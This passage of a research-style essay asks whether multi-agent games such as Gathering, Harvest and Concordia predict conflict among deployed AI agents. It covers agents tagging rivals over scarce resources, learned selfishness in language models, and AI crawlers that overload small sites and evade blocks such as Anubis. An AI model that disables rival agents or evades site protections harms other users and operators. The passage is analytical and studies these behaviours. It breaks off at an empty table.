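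Willis and colleagues describe one such safeguard. If an assistant's strategy is a fixed program, developers can read it, test it and reject it before anyone uses it. People would then oversee the policy as a whole instead of each decision. This could catch a program that attacks rivals outright, but it might miss problems that arise only in a group. For example, a reviewer might find it reasonable for a program to contribute only after enough others have, but if every program in a group follows this rule, none will ever contribute.

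The other side's main reply is that competition can gradually weaken a developer's restraint. Tewolde and colleagues point out that cooperative prompts and training help only if users and model providers choose to use them. They also simulated a population in which better-scoring models gained users. Without any rules to support cooperation, GPT-4o disappeared from the population, and cooperation, which was low at the start, fell further.

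However, these results don't show that developers' safeguards fail. The models were told to maximise points in an abstract game where nobody came to harm, so there was little for their safety training to prevent. A game between models can show that restraint puts a player at a disadvantage, but not whether companies will loosen their safeguards to win customers.

### Contracts, reputation and the management of commons

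A tagged player in Gathering can't complain, sue, move to another patch or refuse to deal with the culprit again. People in real dilemmas can often do at least one of these, and many manage shared resources without collapse. The standard source is *Governing the Commons* (1990) by political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who compared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users run.

One of Ostrom's cases, the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, began rather like Gathering. Fishers competed for the best spots, sometimes violently. In the 1970s they started to assign the spots by lot, and each boat moved to the next spot every day so everyone had a turn at the good ones. Enforcement took little effort, because anyone who took another boat's spot would meet its rightful user there. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear limits on who may use the resource, monitoring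 by people who answer to the users, and penalties that start small. She also documented commons whose users never managed to set up such an arrangement. Her work shows that people can avoid collapse, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether rules of this general kind work on language models:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds.
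- With reputation, partners change every round, but each player can see its new partner's record.
- With mediation, players may hand their decision to a neutral program that acts according to how many others have done so.
- With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0. Suppose a contract requires a lone defector to give its victim 2 points. The defector then ends with 1 and the victim with 2, so each player scores more by cooperating, whatever the other does.

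The table gives welfare on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows welfare after 1,000 steps of selection in favour of better-scoring models. The researchers could not calculate this figure for reputation.

| Rule added | Welfare with all models equally common | Welfare after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners included | 23% | – |
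| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

This is probably the sceptics' best evidence. Selection favoured selfish assistants in the large anonymous groups that Willis and colleagues simulated, but here the same kind of pressure favoured cooperation once the rules rewarded it. A forecast from a game without such rules could therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

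But of these rules, reputation helped least, although online markets rely on it heavily. The models were less cooperative towards partners who had cooperated in the previous round than towards partners with no record. Enforcement of contracts in the experiment was also automatic and free. In real deployments, somebody has to establish who did what and collect the payment, and a court that takes months is little help to agents that act many times a minute. The assistants in Willis and colleagues' example of an overloaded online service also can't tell each other apart, so they have nobody to sign a contract with and no record to consult. Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments need reputation systems, channels for communication or limits on what agents may do. The argument from institutions looks strong for agents that trade on enforceable terms for known firms, and weak for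 anonymous agents on shared infrastructure.

### "Aggression" as a label

HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* presented the Gathering result as an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines. The researchers had measured what their graph calls "beam-use rate (aggressiveness)". *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), an unsigned post from the Dutch research project REINS, says one can conclude only that the system "optimises a function". The post mixes up the results of the two games, but this point doesn't depend on them. Ken Payne's *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines* (2017) contrasts the agents with people, whose readiness to cooperate and fight he traces to a long history of conflict between groups. The agents in what he calls a "toy universe" weighed only individual gain.

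The usual reply is that behaviour is the right thing to measure, because a tagged player loses its apples whatever the other player's reason for tagging it. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a study of cooperation among learning agents, praises sequential social dilemmas because they judge cooperation by observed behaviour. Payne accepts much of this, since he adds that groups of AI systems will still face scarce resources and possible conflict over them.

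The reply seems right about damage. But the label misleads when people reason from it, because they expect someone they call aggressive to be hostile in other settings too, and how often an agent uses its beam in one game gives no grounds for that. It is also unclear which conduct outside the game should count as equivalent to tagging. A shop that undercuts a rival takes its customers much as a tagger takes apples, but the shop disables nobody, and buyers gain. Researchers who choose the equivalent only after seeing the data could find aggression in almost any market.

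### The record of earlier simulations, and what sceptics would have to explain

The arguments so far give reasons to expect the games to predict badly. Arnold (2015) argues in *How Models Fail* that an older family of models did predict badly. He finds "practically no successful instances of empirical application" in over 30 years of simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The most cited example was a 1987 study of how fish approach a predator together. Ten years later, its author and a colleague more or less concluded that nobody could obtain the data needed to confirm or refute the model.

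In a review of Arnold's earlier book *Explaining Altruism*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman replies that modellers leave out most causes on purpose, to study a few in isolation. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, or suggest a cause to look for, without predicting anything. This is a good defence of Gathering as a demonstration, but not as a forecast of how deployed agents will behave.

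*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls the real-world validity of simulations built on language models a major open question, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes the methods for checking it as "nascent". According to *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), researchers who simulate social media tend to check only whether the text superficially resembles real posts. These criticisms mostly concern models that stand in for people. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) expressly excludes game agents and systems built to complete tasks. A simulation of language-model agents can use the same model that is deployed, so that only the setting differs.

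Suppose realistic tests and field data showed agents disabling their rivals, and more often as resources ran short. Sceptics could call the damage accidental, since a crowded service fails more easily, but accidents should hurt an agent's own work about as often as its rivals'. They could blame the prompts, in which case the attacks should stop when the wording changes. Or they could blame missing institutions, in which case attacks should be rare among agents with known owners and binding contracts. Sceptics would have the most trouble explaining deliberate damage to rivals by agents with ordinary instructions and working oversight.

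Loukides could still reply that the conduct was predictable from the incentives and that the game added nothing, since he wrote that shooting as part of an efficient strategy is "exactly what I would expect". He would then be conceding that the pattern carries over and disputing only whether anyone needed a simulation to predict it.

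## The view that only the conditions for conflict carry over

A more limited claim, between these two positions, is that a game can show which changes raise or lower conflict, but not how much conflict a deployed system will have. In a deployment that resembles Gathering, someone who holds this view would expect attacks on rivals to become more common as a resource runs short. They would not predict whether attacks would happen daily or yearly, because the rate also depends on the agents' training, the actions available to them and the people who supervise them.

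Such a forecast can still be useful, because an operator deciding whether to add capacity, identify the agents or fine offenders mainly needs to know whether each change would increase or reduce conflict. But it is difficult to decide which game a deployment resembles.

### One payoff table, two predictions

The best support for this view is the 2017 finding that larger networks had opposite effects in Gathering and Wolfpack, although both games can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo and colleagues treat the choice between the two kinds of game as largely separate from payoffs. For example, agents must coordinate to let a partner through a narrow corridor, while in other places they must coordinate to block a rival. Two such situations could have the same four payoffs and still differ in which behaviour learners find first.

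Changing the agents' patience or stored experience shifted defection in the same direction in both games. Some findings may therefore hold across many dilemmas, but two games are too few to show which ones.

### Six questions about a deployment

The experiments suggest which features to compare when matching a deployment to a game. Scarcity is an obvious first one, since agents have little to fight over if a resource grows back faster than they can use it.

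It also matters whether one agent can disable another. Agents that share computing time and can cancel one another's jobs have a power similar to the beam in Gathering, but two shops' pricing programs have no way to disable each other.

If agents can disable each other, which ones do so depends partly on how soon they would benefit. Patient agents tagged more, probably because the benefit of tagging was delayed. If cancelling a rival's job freed a processor at once, an impatient agent would have nearly as much reason to do it as a patient one.

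A fourth question is which behaviour is harder to learn. Aggression was the harder skill in Gathering, but in a deployed system, cancelling another agent's job may take a single command. Conflict could then appear early, and more capable agents might use their added ability for something else, such as working out a schedule that suits everyone.

Whether agents can recognise each other matters because retaliation depends on it. Who bears the loss also matters. In Gathering, the victim bore the loss from being removed, and longer removal times led to more tagging. If a court made the attacker pay for every hour that its rival was down, longer outages should make attacks less attractive rather than more.

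The answers may fit different games. The computing pool has a kind of beam, as Gathering does, but the two differ in how hard the beam is to use. A forecaster then has to decide which similarity matters more for the prediction.

### AI crawlers and small websites

Willis and colleagues mention AI crawlers, which collect training data for language models. These crawlers caused outages at SourceHut, a small code-hosting company. Site operators have published enough detail to try matching the crawlers' situation to a simulated social dilemma.

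In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, published in March 2025, SourceHut's founder Drew DeVault (2025) reports dozens of brief outages a week and says that fighting crawlers took between a fifth and all of his working time. The crawlers ignored robots.txt, the file that tells automated visitors what they may fetch, and requested pages that take a lot of computing to produce. In an incident notice from the same month, SourceHut (2025) said it had blocked several cloud providers, including Google's and Microsoft's. It then installed Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before loading a page. Crawlers were still causing outages in August 2026, according to SourceHut (2026).

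Public-interest sites report similar trouble. In *MusicBrainz Server update, 2025-12-16* (2025), MetaBrainz, the non-profit behind the music database MusicBrainz, complained that AI scrapers were overloading its servers and keeping legitimate users out. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) of the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that demand for its content has grown markedly since the beginning of 2024. Slides from Wikimedia attribute 35% of page views, but 65% of the most expensive traffic, to bots. People tend to read popular pages, which the servers store as ready-made copies, while crawlers request everything.

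The scarce thing here is the servers' processing time. The data itself is not scarce, since copying a page doesn't use it up.

A commons game, such as the common pool game of Willis and colleagues, fits web crawling better than Gathering does, because crawlers can't tag each other. A crawler that overloads a site loses access along with everyone else. Sites, rather than other crawlers, do the blocking, and SourceHut's block on whole cloud providers hit careful and careless visitors alike. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the servers that host the Linux source code, also compares crawling to the overuse of a commons when he adds "overscraping" to a list with overfishing, overlogging and overgrazing.

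Even this comparison is imperfect, because heavy harvesting can permanently destroy a fish stock, while a server recovers once the requests stop. Open access may not recover, however, if operators respond by putting more pages behind puzzles and logins.

The timing is also the reverse of Gathering's. Heavy crawling brings in pages immediately, while any penalty, such as being blocked, comes later. Patience should therefore favour restraint, provided the penalty falls on the crawler responsible.

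It usually doesn't, because operators can't recognise the crawlers. DeVault counted tens of thousands of addresses, mostly residential, none of which made more than one request in any period he measured. Ryabitsev-Prime sees three to five requests from an address before it disappears, so by the time he can identify a scraper, it has gone. In August 2026, a crawler swamped the code-hosting server of the Haskell compiler project. Viernickel (2026) found that it had got past Anubis because the filter listed its name with different capitalisation. SourceHut's terms of service, which DeVault quotes in *You cannot have our user's data* (2025), permit automated collection for archives and open-access research, but such rules are hard to enforce against crawlers that nobody can identify.

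In terms of difficulty, crawlers look more like the wolves in Wolfpack. Following every link is easy and works on any site, while restraint takes some knowledge of the site, even where it would save the crawler work. It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power* reports Ryabitsev's estimate that copying the main Linux repository in one go takes about 200 seconds of the server's processor time. Fetching the same 1.48 million changes page by page takes 280 hours, about 5,000 times as much. MusicBrainz also offers its whole data set as a single download.

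If crawling resembles Wolfpack, more capable crawlers should learn the better behaviour, which is harder. So far, some of the added capability seems to have gone into getting past barriers, since crawlers have learned to solve increasingly difficult Anubis puzzles. One possible reason is that a way past Anubis works on every site that uses it, while a routine for MusicBrainz's download works only on MusicBrainz. But that doesn't explain how crawlers behave on code-hosting sites, where the same copying command works almost everywhere.

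Who runs these crawlers is also in some doubt. Ryabitsev-Prime calls the link to AI training a best guess from limited information. DeVault describes the crawlers as adapting deliberately to avoid blocks, whereas Willis and colleagues call the overload at SourceHut accidental. Both may be right, since a company can evade blocks on purpose without meaning to bring a site down. In that case, the company's engineers, rather than the crawler, are probably doing the learning.

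### What happens when everyone pushes

Suppose two crawlers visit the same small site, and each either holds back or pushes (requests pages as fast as it can). The invented figures below show how many pages a crawler fetches per minute, depending on what both crawlers do.

| | Other crawler holds back | Other crawler pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler holds back | R = 40 | S = 10 |
| Crawler pushes | T = 55 | P = 20 if the site slows down, 0 if it fails |

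If the site only slows down, the two crawlers face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets more pages by pushing, whether the other holds back (55 instead of 40) or also pushes (20 instead of 10). So both push and get 20 each, half of what they would get if both held back.

If the site fails when both push, P drops to 0 and the game becomes Chicken. The temptation to push against a restrained crawler is as strong as before, but against a crawler that pushes it is now better to hold back and get 10 than to push and get nothing. The prediction is no longer that everyone pushes. In a large population of crawlers that meet at random in pairs, let p be the share that hold back. Holding back then yields 40p + 10(1 − p) pages on average, and pushing yields 55p. The two are equal when

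$$10 + 30p = 55p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.4$$

Neither behaviour has an advantage when 40% of crawlers hold back and 60% push. With that split, both crawlers push in 36% of meetings, and the site goes down each time.

If the operator improves the server so that two pushing crawlers get 5 pages each instead of none, and the other figures stay the same, the share that hold back falls from 40% to 25%. Once P rises above 10, none hold back. More capacity leads to more pushing here, whereas more apples led to less tagging in Gathering, because some crawlers held back only to avoid bringing down the site. This result depends on the other payoffs. If the improvement raised S by as much as P, the share would stay at 40%.

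If the server is big enough, the crawlers no longer face a dilemma. Each gets 55 pages if it pushes and 40 if it holds back, whatever the other does, so both do better by pushing. People outside the game bear the loss. This seems close to the situation of the Linux servers, where scrapers at one point took about a third of processing capacity without overwhelming them. Willison (2026) quotes Ryabitsev as saying that the servers spend more processor time on scrapers than on all legitimate access. A forecaster who looked only for conflict between crawlers would miss this loss.

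Some sites do fail in the way that Chicken requires. *I Survived My First Probably-AI-Related DDoS*, by rdnlsmith, describes a small website whose processor use stayed near 100% for a week in July 2026, while the server answered many requests with errors. When the load eased, outgoing traffic jumped from a couple of hundred kilobits per second to 13 megabits per second, because the server could deliver the pages again. The crawlers had been getting very little during that week, yet they apparently kept sending requests.

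This counts against the two-player version of Chicken, though not decisively. In that game, a crawler benefits from holding back because its restraint keeps the site running. If 50 others are overloading the site, it goes down either way and the crawler gains nothing from restraint, which fits the low welfare that Willis and colleagues found in large anonymous groups. The crawlers may also never have detected how little they were getting from one small site. And operators write about the crawlers that cause trouble, so any that held back would be missing from these accounts.

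### Choosing the game after the outcome

The crawler case also shows how easily this kind of matching can go wrong. An analyst can call the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma if all the crawlers push, Chicken if some hold back, and no dilemma if they all switch to the single download. An analyst who picks the game after seeing the outcome can always find one that fits, so the choice predicts nothing. Sceptics can fairly say that the middle view, used this way, adds nothing to a description of what happened.

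The reply is that the forecaster must settle the match beforehand, including which of the six answers counts most when they disagree. This is practical for some of the answers. A site operator could send test traffic to a copy of the server and compare how many pages each of two heavy users gets (P) with how many a restrained user gets beside a heavy one (S). If P were larger than S, the operator could rule out Chicken without knowing how any real crawler behaves. A match for crawlers made now would not fully meet this standard, because operators have already given accounts of how crawlers behave.

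Other questions are harder to answer in advance, especially which behaviour is more difficult to learn. Page counts also only approximate what crawler companies want. If a company cares more about complete coverage than the number of pages, the real payoffs could differ considerably from the measured ones. The reply therefore seems sound as a rule, but it limits the middle view to deployments where somebody can measure the payoffs and knows what the agents or their owners want.

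### Where the three views part

Four disputed points separate the middle view from the other two:

- Robustness within simulation. Someone who treats the games as a forecast needs the aggression to survive most changes of map, learner and partner. On the middle view it should survive only those changes that leave the answers to the six questions much as they were.
- The spread of learned conduct in general-purpose models. If training on a game made a language model more aggressive in unrelated work, a disposition would carry over even where the conditions for conflict did not, and the middle view would be too narrow.
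- Real against simulated stakes. A model may treat harm to a rival as an ordinary move when it believes that nobody can get hurt, and act differently when money or equipment is at risk. It may also fail to tell the two apart.
- The effect of real institutions. If contracts, regulators and traffic law only reduce the amount of conflict, the middle view can accommodate them. If they change which conditions produce conflict, a game without them could mislead even about the direction.

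## Whether the aggression survives a change of game, learner or partner

If the aggression in Gathering vanished whenever researchers changed the map, the learning method or the other players, there would be little reason to expect it in deployed systems such as markets, which differ from Gathering far more than these variations do. Researchers have since made all three kinds of change, but they have seldom reported how often one agent attacks another, so much of their evidence concerns defection in general.

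### When tagging saves the apples

Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Gathering, changed the game within the same year. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* keeps the same kind of learner but changes how apples grow. An apple grows back faster when more uncollected apples surround it, and a patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. A group can therefore destroy its own food supply, which is impossible in Gathering. Agents still earn points only for apples, and a hit with the beam removes a rival for 25 steps.

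The researchers tracked four measures of how the group was doing:

- Efficiency is the group's total harvest.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 when everyone collects the same amount.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect apples. It is low for a group that strips the map early.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to sitting out after a hit.

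For about 900 episodes apples were plentiful and tagging brought no benefit, so the agents soon learned not to do it. They then became so good at harvesting that they emptied the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. From about episode 1,500 they learned that tagging a rival when apples were very scarce left more for the tagger. Tagging became more common, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

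The recovery happened because tagging took agents out of play, so fewer were harvesting at any moment and the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam in a similar experiment, the agents' harvesting was much less sustainable. Here, a group that tagged freely collected more than it had before learning to tag, whereas in Gathering, two agents that tagged each other usually collected less than a peaceful pair.

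The link between aggression and scarcity held only in part. As in Gathering, agents began to tag when apples were scarce, but they then went on to tag at higher and higher levels of abundance. If deployed agents learned in the same way, extra capacity might do more to prevent a conflict than to end one.

Tagging also let agents keep others out. In one experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire the beam. It took over a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others, which mostly exhausted the rest of the map. When all the agents could fire, maps that made exclusion easier led to greater inequality. Walled regions with a single entrance were easy to guard, and the first agent to learn how to guard one could take most of the apples for a long time.

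The individual agent's interest still differed from the group's. Late in training, an agent did better by tagging no matter how many others tagged, so the stable outcome was for every agent to tag. But the average harvest was highest when seven players refrained, because some tagging protected the commons while too much wasted part of the harvest. Unlike the fishers at Alanya, the simulated agents had no way to agree on a rule for sharing the best spots.

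### Agents that dislike inequality

Another early experiment changed what the agents wanted. Edward Hughes and colleagues, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), borrowed a formula from behavioural economics in which a player dislikes earning either less or more than others. For N agents, agent i learns from this adjusted reward instead of its own reward r:

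$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The first sum lowers the agent's reward when others earn more, as envy would, and the second lowers it when others earn less, as guilt would. The weights α and β set the strength of each.

The guilt term makes exploiting others less rewarding, while the envy term gives an agent a reason to punish those who take too much, even when punishing them earns no apples. Hughes and colleagues reported that both could support cooperation, guilt most clearly in a game where agents must clean a shared river and envy in an apple-harvesting commons. Envy therefore supported cooperation partly by making agents more willing to attack.

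Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*) later tested the method in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2, using α = 5 and β = 0.05. It failed to produce cooperation with these payoffs or with rescaled versions of them.

The formula shows why. A lone defector earns 3 more than its victim, so guilt reduces its payoff from 0 to 0 − 0.05 × 3 = −0.15, which is still better than the −1 it would get by cooperating. Envy cuts the victim's payoff from −3 to −3 − 5 × 3 = −18, which makes cooperating with a defector even less attractive. Guilt would remove the temptation to defect only if β were above one third, and mutual defection would still be stable because an agent that switched to cooperating alone would get −18. With two actions and no means of punishment, envy can only increase the fear of being exploited.

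Altmann and colleagues' result shows that the effect of inequity aversion depends on using weights that suit the game and on whether the game lets agents punish. It doesn't show that inequity aversion fails in general, because they tested only one pair of weights and were promoting a rival method.

### A newer learner in nine games

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a broader check in *SocialJax*, using nine games and a different learner. Their agents mostly use proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. The researchers trained each agent on its own reward alone, and then on a reward shared by the whole group. The table gives the average return in each case and the motive for defecting that the researchers identified from the payoffs.

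| Game | Own reward only | Fully shared reward | Main motive for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 164 | fear |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 420 | fear |
| Harvest, rooms with one entrance | 71 | 338 | fear |
| Harvest, rooms with two entrances | 69 | 342 | fear |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 | greed |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 | greed |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 398 | fear |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 505 | fear |
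| Prisoner's Dilemma arena | 144 | 227 | greed |

In all nine games, agents that learned from their own reward did worse than agents that learned from a shared reward. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if agents clean a nearby river, the first group harvested almost nothing, because cleaning earns no points. This is good evidence that defection doesn't depend on the Q-networks of 2017 or on one map.

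The motive for defecting changes with the game. Most of the 2017 dilemmas in Gathering involved both greed and fear. In the Harvest games, which derive from Perolat and colleagues' game, an agent does better by cooperating if everyone else cooperates, but not if some others defect. On the open map, a single defector is enough to ruin the harvest for the group, since it takes the last apple in a patch. A measure that leads agents to expect cooperation from their partners might therefore reduce defection in Harvest but do nothing in Clean Up, where agents defect because others cooperate.

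These games provide less evidence about aggression. Among those without a beam, Coins comes closest to testing it. As Du and colleagues describe the game, an agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. If both agents take every coin, whatever its colour, each can expect to earn nothing. However, the loss is automatic, so an agent needs no skill to inflict it.

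The Harvest games include a beam, but their results differ from those of 2017. Perolat and colleagues' agents eventually preserved the apples by tagging each other. Guo and colleagues' agents left only one or two apples on the map when rewarded individually, compared with about 18 to 24 when they shared the reward. Rooms with a single entrance, which an agent could guard, made almost no difference. This may be because all agents shared one network in the main training runs, so none could learn to guard a room before the others did. The researchers measured apples and returns in these games, so it is unclear whether the agents tagged rarely or tagged without effect.

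The remedies also depended on the game. Guo and colleagues varied how much weight each agent gave another agent's reward relative to its own. In Coop Mining, where two or more agents must work together to mine gold, a weight of one quarter was enough for nearly the best result. Clean Up needed a weight of one half, and the open Harvest map needed full sharing.

Another method gave agents a target for how others' average reward should compare with their own. When the target was equality, returns rose from 12 to 160 in Coins but fell from about 80 to about 70 in the three Harvest games. A group that strips the map of apples can still divide them equally, which may be why the equality target didn't help in Harvest. These results are a further reason to doubt that a preference that produces cooperation in one game will do so in another.

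### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

Opponent-shaping methods let agents take account of each other's learning, which the Gathering agents did not do. An ordinary learner changes its policy to earn more against the other player's current behavior. A shaping learner also considers how the change would affect what the other player learns next. It may therefore give up an immediate gain from defecting because taking it would teach its partner to defect.

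Altmann and colleagues compared their own method with two opponent-shaping methods, LOLA and its refinement POLA, using results from the papers that introduced them. In two-player Coins, agents trained with POLA took fewer of each other's coins than those trained with LOLA or inequity aversion. Agents that learn from their own reward therefore don't inevitably defect. But opponent shaping takes a lot of computation for large networks, and it needs access to the other player's internal parameters, which competing firms are unlikely to give each other.

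DRIVE, the method Altmann and colleagues propose, needs less information. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and the reported one, and both agents adjust their rewards by that amount. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a lone defector reports 0, and its victim, who averages −3, replies with −3. The defector ends up with −3 and the victim with 0, which makes cooperating better whatever the other player does.

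DRIVE agents cooperated more than LOLA, POLA and ordinary learners in two-player Coins, including when the size of the rewards changed during training. They also did well in a twelve-player Harvest game with a beam. However, the method assumes that agents report honestly and apply the reward adjustment to themselves. An agent that sends false replies can impose undeserved penalties, and if nobody takes part, the agents go back to ordinary learning. Somebody therefore has to enforce DRIVE, as with the similar contracts that Tewolde and colleagues gave to language models.

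### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together adapt to each other, so they may behave differently with strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 scenarios to test this. Researchers let a population of agents learn a game, then place some of them in the same game with bots they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an expanded version, explains that without such a test, researchers may mistake agents' familiarity with each other for progress, and that behaviour which depends on this familiarity is unlikely to work in the real world.

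The 2017 payoff matrices for Gathering also include pairings of policies from separate training runs, but all of those policies had learned the same game by the same method, so the pairings do not show how a policy behaves with a partner trained differently.

Melting Pot is a better test of competence than of aggression. *Beyond the high score* (2025), an analysis of a contest built on it, explains that an entry's score is the average reward of the tested agents, scaled so that the worst of the organisers' reference agents gets 0 and the best gets 1. An agent could score highly by cooperating well or by exploiting naive partners, so researchers would have to look at its behaviour to learn whether it was aggressive.

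*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to that contest, which tested language-model agents. It drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the surrounding code, which managed the agent's memory and determined the model's prompts.

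The agents played in text, describing what they wanted to do, and a game master (another program built on a language model) decided what happened. There were five settings:

- friends choosing a pub
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt

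Teams developed their agents on public versions of these settings. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones, with different places, times, group sizes and partners. In some tests, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group, while in others it joined a group of unfamiliar agents.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, which suggests they had fitted the agents to those scenarios.

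The rankings changed when the leading agents played each other. The agent that came first in the main test ranked last of six in this round under Elo, a rating system from chess, and finished below the baseline. It came fourth under three other ways of scoring the same results. The agent that had come fourth in the main test won this round under every method. A company that chose an agent by its score against one set of partners could therefore make a poor choice for a different set.

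Smith and colleagues found selfish decisions among the common failures in this contest, but they also found agents that lost track of their task, and they attributed many of the failures to the small model. Low scores therefore don't indicate hostility. The results are better evidence that cooperative skill transfers poorly than that aggression carries over.

### One model, several versions of a game

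*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, October 2026) kept each model's setup simple and varied the game and the prompt. It used the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. The player who ends it takes 75% of a shared pot and leaves 25% to the other. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 with every pass, so a player who ends the game at the first turn gets 30 and leaves 10, while one who ends it at the sixth and last turn gets 180 and leaves 60.

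Both players gain if the game continues, but a purely selfish player would stop at the first turn. At the sixth turn, the second player would take 180 and leave the first player only 60. Expecting this, the first player would stop at the fifth turn and take 150. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn.

The researchers tested eight models in two versions of the game. If the last player passes, both players get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other. In one prompt, the researchers asked the model to choose as a participant, and in another, to predict a participant's choice. The results depended more on the model than on the version of the game or the prompt. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B nearly always stopped at most turns. GPT-5.1 passed at every turn in the version with the equal split. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later,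 stopped at every turn from the third onwards.

This is only weak evidence that each model carries a disposition from one game to the next, because the two versions differ only in what happens after the last turn. Larger changes can matter more, as Tewolde and colleagues found when they added rules that reward cooperation. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B also passed a comprehension test on the game less than 23% of the time, so their apparent selfishness may be partly confusion. All eight models answered without the step-by-step reasoning that an agent would normally use in deployment.

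Saponara and colleagues also gave the models a standard questionnaire about dividing points between oneself and another person. The models' answers changed with the prompt and even with the order of the options. They did not predict how the models played, although people's answers do correlate with cooperation in the centipede game. When the researchers told a model which social preferences to act on, its play changed accordingly, and more generous preferences generally made it less likely to stop. A model's default play may therefore not predict how an agent behaves when its owner has given it different instructions.

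### Which findings held and which reversed

Defection under individual reward is the most robust finding. It appeared with Q-networks and a newer learner, in both greed-driven and fear-driven games. Defection weakened or disappeared mainly when researchers changed the rewards or let agents take account of each other's learning.

There is less evidence on aggression. Scarcity led agents to tag each other in two games, but the same group of researchers built both games and used the same kind of learner in each. In the second game, agents kept tagging after the scarcity ended. Tagging had opposite effects on the group's harvest in the two games, just as larger neural networks had opposite effects in Gathering and Wolfpack.

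Language models' Concordia rankings depended on their partners, and changing the model version altered play more than a modest change to the game did. A test result may therefore apply only to the version tested and to partners like those in the test.

This pattern fits the middle view better than a general forecast of aggression, because how the agents treated each other depended on how the resource grew, whether they could exclude rivals and what they were rewarded for. It also counts against the strong sceptical claim that the results are accidents of one game's design, at least for defection.

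## Whether training language models on games changes how they behave outside them

A language model that learns a game can later use the same network to write code or deal with customers, whereas a Gathering network can only play Gathering. Training on the game changes the language model's network, so it could also change behaviour unrelated to the game. A model that had learned to attack rivals over scarce apples might then sabotage a colleague's work where nothing was scarce, a possibility the middle view leaves out.

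There is less evidence that trained behaviour carries over the more the new setting differs from the training. Some experiments show that training on one game changes play in similar games. A few show that narrow training changes conduct in unrelated tasks in text or in a test environment. None of the experiments below observed a trained model doing work with real effects, where it might spend money or delete another agent's files.

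### Learning to claim every coin

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models, which cooperate by default, still do so after ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas. They used open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself, with no instruction to be selfish, and each copy learned only from its own score. The researchers ran the same game several times from the same starting conditions and reinforced the moves in runs that scored better than the others.

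The first of the three games was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the options renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. In the second, two players divided hats, books and balls, and each could see what the items were worth to the other. The third, Trust-and-Split, added conversation. Each player privately received a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two exchanged messages before each claimed a number of the ten coins. Each coin was worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. If the claims added up to more than ten, the game divided the coins in proportion to the claims.

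The best joint plan is for both players to report their hands truthfully and give all the coins to whoever values them more. Each player then gets 100 points with a winning hand and nothing with a losing one, for an average of 50. If both always claim all the coins, each gets five, worth 50 points with a winning hand or 5 with a losing one, for an average of 27.5. The other two payoffs are calculated the same way.

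| | Partner follows the plan | Partner always claims everything |
|---|---|---|
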